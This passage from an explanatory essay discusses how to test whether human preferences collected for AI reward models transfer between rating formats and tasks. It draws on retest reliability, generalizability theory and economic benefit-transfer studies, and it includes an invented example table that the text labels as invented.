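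The two agreement rates are each based on 500 independent comparisons and have standard errors of about two percentage points. The estimate of *d* is less certain, with a standard error of nearly four points, so the true share of reversals could plausibly be from 12% to 26%. If the 500 answers came from only ten people, the estimates would be even less certain, because each person's answers tend to resemble one another.

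### When the assumptions fail

People may make more errors in one format than in the other. If *a* is the agreement between formats, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the retest rates in each, the calculation becomes

$$1-2d = \frac{2a-1}{\sqrt{(2r_1-1)(2r_2-1)}}$$

Researchers apply the same kind of noise correction to correlations between risk measures. If people repeat only 74% of their verdicts in the scoring format, the estimated share of reversals falls from 19% to 14%. A perfect model of comparisons would still get 75% of those verdicts right, but no model could get more than 85%. The change of preferences would then account for a loss of 10 points instead of 15, so the design needs retests in both formats.

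Errors may also cluster on certain pairs. People could have an 82% retest rate if they always gave the same answer on 64% of pairs and chose at random on the other 36%. The noise ceiling would then be 82%. If the random choices fell on the same pairs in both formats, real reversals would affect only 12% of all pairs, and a perfect model of comparisons would be 70% accurate in the scoring format.

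Asking people to judge each pair four times would distinguish evenly spread errors from a pattern in which they choose at random on some pairs and always give the same answer on the rest. The four answers would split two against two on about 5% of pairs if errors were evenly spread, but on nearly 14% under the other pattern. Asking three times would not be enough, because both patterns predict three identical answers 73% of the time. A developer could run this test fairly cheaply by collecting four judgements on each of a few hundred pairs.

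Memory is hard to control for because it can bias the results in either direction. People who remember their first answer may repeat it when retested in the same format, which makes their answers look too reliable and exaggerates the effect of changing the format. If they also try to be consistent when the format changes, memory hides that effect. A longer gap between tests reduces both problems but gives people more time to change their minds.

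### Reading the transfer table

These invented results combine the two occasions and show what the developer might find. Each row is a reward model, each column is a set of test judgements, and each figure is the percentage of those judgements that the model predicted correctly.

| Trained on | Medical, compared | Medical, scored | Poems, compared | Poems, scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, compared | 88 | 85 | 58 | 57 |
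| Medical, scored | 84 | 87 | 56 | 58 |
| Poems, compared | 64 | 62 | 80 | 69 |
| Poems, scored | 62 | 65 | 69 | 80 |
| Noise ceiling | 95 | 95 | 90 | 90 |

The figures are best compared within a column, because some sets of judgements are harder to predict than others. In the last column, the model trained on comparisons of poems gets 69%, while the model trained on scores gets 80%. We would expect this loss if 19% of preferences reversed. For medical advice, changing the format lowers the result by only two to four points, so a developer could reasonably combine the two formats there.

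Models do much worse when the task changes, but the table doesn't show why. People may value different things in a poem than in medical advice, or the model may handle unfamiliar material badly. Retests can't separate these causes, because nobody judges the same text as both a poem and medical advice.

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, built a similar table from 44 groups of people who had put money values on gambles. They fitted each model to one group and tested it on the others. Flexible machine-learning methods beat standard economic formulas in 38 of the 44 groups when the training and test data came from the same group. But when the models were tested on other groups, the upper end of the range of likely errors was about twice as high for the flexible methods as for the formulas.

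New gambles, rather than new people, seem to be the main reason the flexible methods transferred poorly. Flexible methods and economic formulas transferred almost equally well between 30 national samples that had valued nearly the same gambles, but the flexible methods did much worse when the test used different gambles. For example, suppose that people value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. A decision tree trained only on this answer will predict $3 for any gamble, even one that pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise. A standard economic formula fitted to the same answer gives about $10.90 for that gamble. Reward models are also very flexible, so testing them on new kinds of text is at least as important as testing them in new formats.

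A small table also gives little information about contexts outside it. If contexts are like random draws from one population, the formula in Andrews and colleagues gives a probability of at least (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) that the error in a new context will be no higher than the worst error in a table of *n* contexts. This minimum is only 50% for three contexts and reaches 90% with 19.

### Separating the quality from the method

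High agreement between two judgements may mean only that people made them in the same way. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to detect this. They treated every psychological test as a combination of a trait, such as honesty, and a method, such as a questionnaire. To separate the two, a researcher has to measure several traits by several methods and calculate the correlations between all the measures.

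One of their examples, from 1934, used ratings by classmates and a word-association test to measure the same traits in schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the two measures of courtesy correlated at only 0.13, and the two measures of honesty at only 0.12. The ratings probably reflected a general opinion of each child more than courtesy or honesty specifically.

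In another example, people's attitudes towards their father and their boss had a correlation of 0.64 when an interviewer asked about both. But attitudes towards the boss in the interview had a correlation of −0.10 with attitudes towards the boss on a checklist. With only the interviews, the researchers could have mistaken an effect of the method for evidence of a general attitude to authority.

For AI answers, the traits could be qualities such as accuracy and warmth, and the methods could be formats. Campbell and Fiske would expect accuracy ratings in the two formats to correlate well. That correlation should be higher than the one between accuracy in one format and warmth in the other, and higher than the one between accuracy and warmth in the same format. The qualities should also be related to each other in a similar way in both formats. If annotators call every answer they like both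 accurate and warm, the results will fail at least some of these tests, even if a retest shows excellent agreement.

A developer can apply a similar check to the transfer table. The model trained on comparisons of medical advice scores 85% when the format changes and 58% when the task changes. If those figures were reversed, the model would probably have learned general habits for comparing answers, such as picking the longer one, and little about medical advice.

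The original method uses raw correlations, so a noisy format can appear to measure a different quality. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, correct for this by using several questions to measure each quality, and add formal statistical tests. They also allow occasions or contexts to replace methods, and treat differences between them as possibly meaningful. This suits preferences because a developer may have good reasons to follow those expressed in either format.

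### Splitting the variation into its sources

Generalizability theory is a statistical method for estimating how much each part of a measurement procedure contributes to the differences between scores. Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, explains it with a writing test in which several raters mark several essays by each student. Real differences between students have a variance of 0.25. Differences in how well each student handles particular essay topics add 0.15, and differences in how raters rank the students add only 0.04. Adding essays would therefore improve the test more than adding raters.

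The same method can split the scores of AI answers among the person, the answer, the format and the occasion. The combinations of these sources are the most useful part for questions about transfer:

| Source of variation | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Answer | People agree on it in every format and on every occasion |
| Answer and person | People have different tastes |
| Answer and format | Some answers do better in one format |
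| Answer, person and format | People's preferences change with the format in different ways |
| Format | One format produces higher scores for everything |
| Answer and occasion | Everyone's opinion of some answers changes over time |

The theory also separates errors in the order of answers from errors in their level. Suppose many people score answers from 0 to 100, both one at a time and side by side. Differences between answers that hold across formats have a variance of 200, differences that depend on the format add 50, and an overall difference between the formats adds 75. If only the order of the answers matters, the reliability of a single format is 200/(200 + 50), or 0.80. If the level matters too, perhaps because a chatbot shows only answers that score above 60, the reliability is 200/(200 + 50 + 75), or 0.62. Pairwise choices alone can't show the difference in level, so at least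 two of the contexts need to use the same rating scale.

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) applies this method to AI systems' own preferences. Hung also ran the analysis on simulated data in which the way of asking had no effect. The share of variation attributed to the way of asking should have been zero, but it averaged 0.28, partly because each estimate was based on few answers. A developer should run the same check with simulated annotators before attributing any effect to a format.

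Hung also calculated that doubling the repetitions from five to ten would raise the study's reliability from 0.35 to 0.38, while doubling the ways of asking from five to ten would raise it to 0.52. If formats affect human annotators strongly too, a developer will learn more by adding formats than by repeating the same ones. Testing two formats is enough to compare those two, but it gives only a very rough idea of how much preferences vary between formats in general.

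### Five possible results

| Result | What the developer would see | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Full transfer | People agree with themselves as often across formats as in retests | Use one reward model for both formats |
| Order but not level | Answers keep their order but score higher in one format | Keep the rankings and set new thresholds |
| Clear-cut pairs only | Strong preferences survive the change and slight ones don't | Trust only large differences in score |
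| A regular shift | Reversals follow a feature such as length | Give the model the format as an input |
| No transfer | People repeat their answers within each format, but the formats agree only about half the time | Collect judgements in the context where people will use the system |

A developer could easily mistake some of these patterns for others. If agreement is 82% in retests and 80% across formats, each measured on 500 comparisons, the real difference could still be as large as seven points. To claim full transfer, the developer therefore needs a much larger sample or has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter.

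Slight preferences are less stable even within a single format, so random error alone can make it look as if only clear-cut pairs transfer. To check, the developer could group the pairs by how strongly people felt in the first session, then compare agreement after a retest in the same format with agreement after a change of format in each group. If agreement on slight preferences is just as low after the retest as after the change of format, the new format isn't the cause. The developer should test for a regular shift on new answers, because almost any set of reversals will seem to follow some feature if the developer tries enough features.

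If people don't give the same answers when asked again in the same format, the developer can't use poor agreement between formats to judge whether preferences carry over. There would be little evidence that people had a preference to carry over.

### What happens when economists transfer values

Environmental economists have run tests of this kind for decades. Governments often need to know what cleaner rivers or new woodland are worth to people, but original surveys are expensive, so economists reuse values from earlier ones. Boyle, Parmeter and colleagues define this benefit transfer as using values from one "study site" to estimate a value for a different policy, at another place or time. To test it, researchers carry out an original study at the second site as well and calculate the error:

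$$\text{error} = \left|\frac{\text{transferred value}}{\text{original value}} - 1\right| \times 100\%$$

If the transferred value is $30 per household and the new study finds $20, the error is 50%. When researchers have data from several sites, they treat each site in turn as the target, much as in the transfer table.

*What can we learn from benefit transfer errors?* (Kaul, Boyle and colleagues, 2013) collected 1,071 benefit transfer errors from 31 studies and found a median of 39%. Slides by Kaul and colleagues give a mean of 172% and a maximum of 7,496%, so a few transfers had very large errors. After they removed the most extreme 14% of errors, the median was 33% and the mean was 42%.

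Transferring a formula usually worked better than transferring a single value. In an example from the OECD's *Value transfer*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, the amount people would pay rises with income and education and falls by 0.3 for each extra year of age. If people at the new site are ten years older on average, the formula lowers the estimate by 3, while a simple transfer leaves it unchanged. A reward model can similarly take the format or the user's situation as an input, but the relationship it learned may not hold in a new context, just as the formula may not hold at a new site. Kaul and colleagues also found smaller errors when economists combined data from several studies, and larger errors for changes in environmental quality than for changes in quantity.

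These percentages can't be converted into expected losses for reward models. They measure errors in amounts of money, and most of the transfers changed the place and the population, sometimes without changing how researchers asked. The value from the new site is also an estimate, so some of the error comes from the benchmark. The more useful precedent is that economists judge an error by the decision it affects. The OECD chapter suggests that an error of around 40% may be acceptable in a first look at several policies, but that a court setting compensation for environmental damage needs more accuracy. By the same reasoning, a reward model that loses ten points in a new format may be good enough to choose between drafts of a poem, but not between answers about a dangerous medicine.

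### Where the evidence has gaps

Several studies come close to parts of this design:

| Study | Same people in two formats | Retest in the same format | Models trained on people's answers in each context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues, AI answers | No | No | No, GPT-3.5 supplied the answers |
| Wang and colleagues, AI answers | Yes, in one sitting | No | Yes, but tested on other data |
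| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, AI answers | No | Yes, ten people | No |
| Zhao and colleagues, paintings | Yes, after two days | Comparisons only | No |
| Keswani and colleagues, kidney patients | No | Yes | Yes, one for each session |
| Holzmeister and Stefan, gambles | Yes, in one session | No | No |

None of these studies had the same people judge the same AI answers one at a time on one day and in pairs on another, with a retest in each format. None trained one reward model on people's separate scores and another on the same people's comparisons, then tested each on the other format. Results for several tasks are also missing, so we can't tell whether changing the format matters more for poems than for medical advice, as it does in the invented table.

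Chatbot companies would also benefit from comparing a user's thumbs-up on a reply with the same user's opinion of it a few weeks later. OpenAI, for example, already collects the thumbs-up and would only need to add the later question.

Ghafouri and colleagues list what preference datasets need so that researchers can check them: repeated items across sessions, equivalent questions in different words, random presentation order, and several items for each quality, with a record of who judged them. The list covers changes of occasion and wording but not of format. A company that already pays annotators could test this by sending a small share of pairs back to the same people a week later, half in the original format and half as single answers to score. With 1,000 such pairs, it could estimate the share of reversals about as precisely as in the worked example, if it spread the pairs over many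 annotators and could assume similar error rates in both formats.
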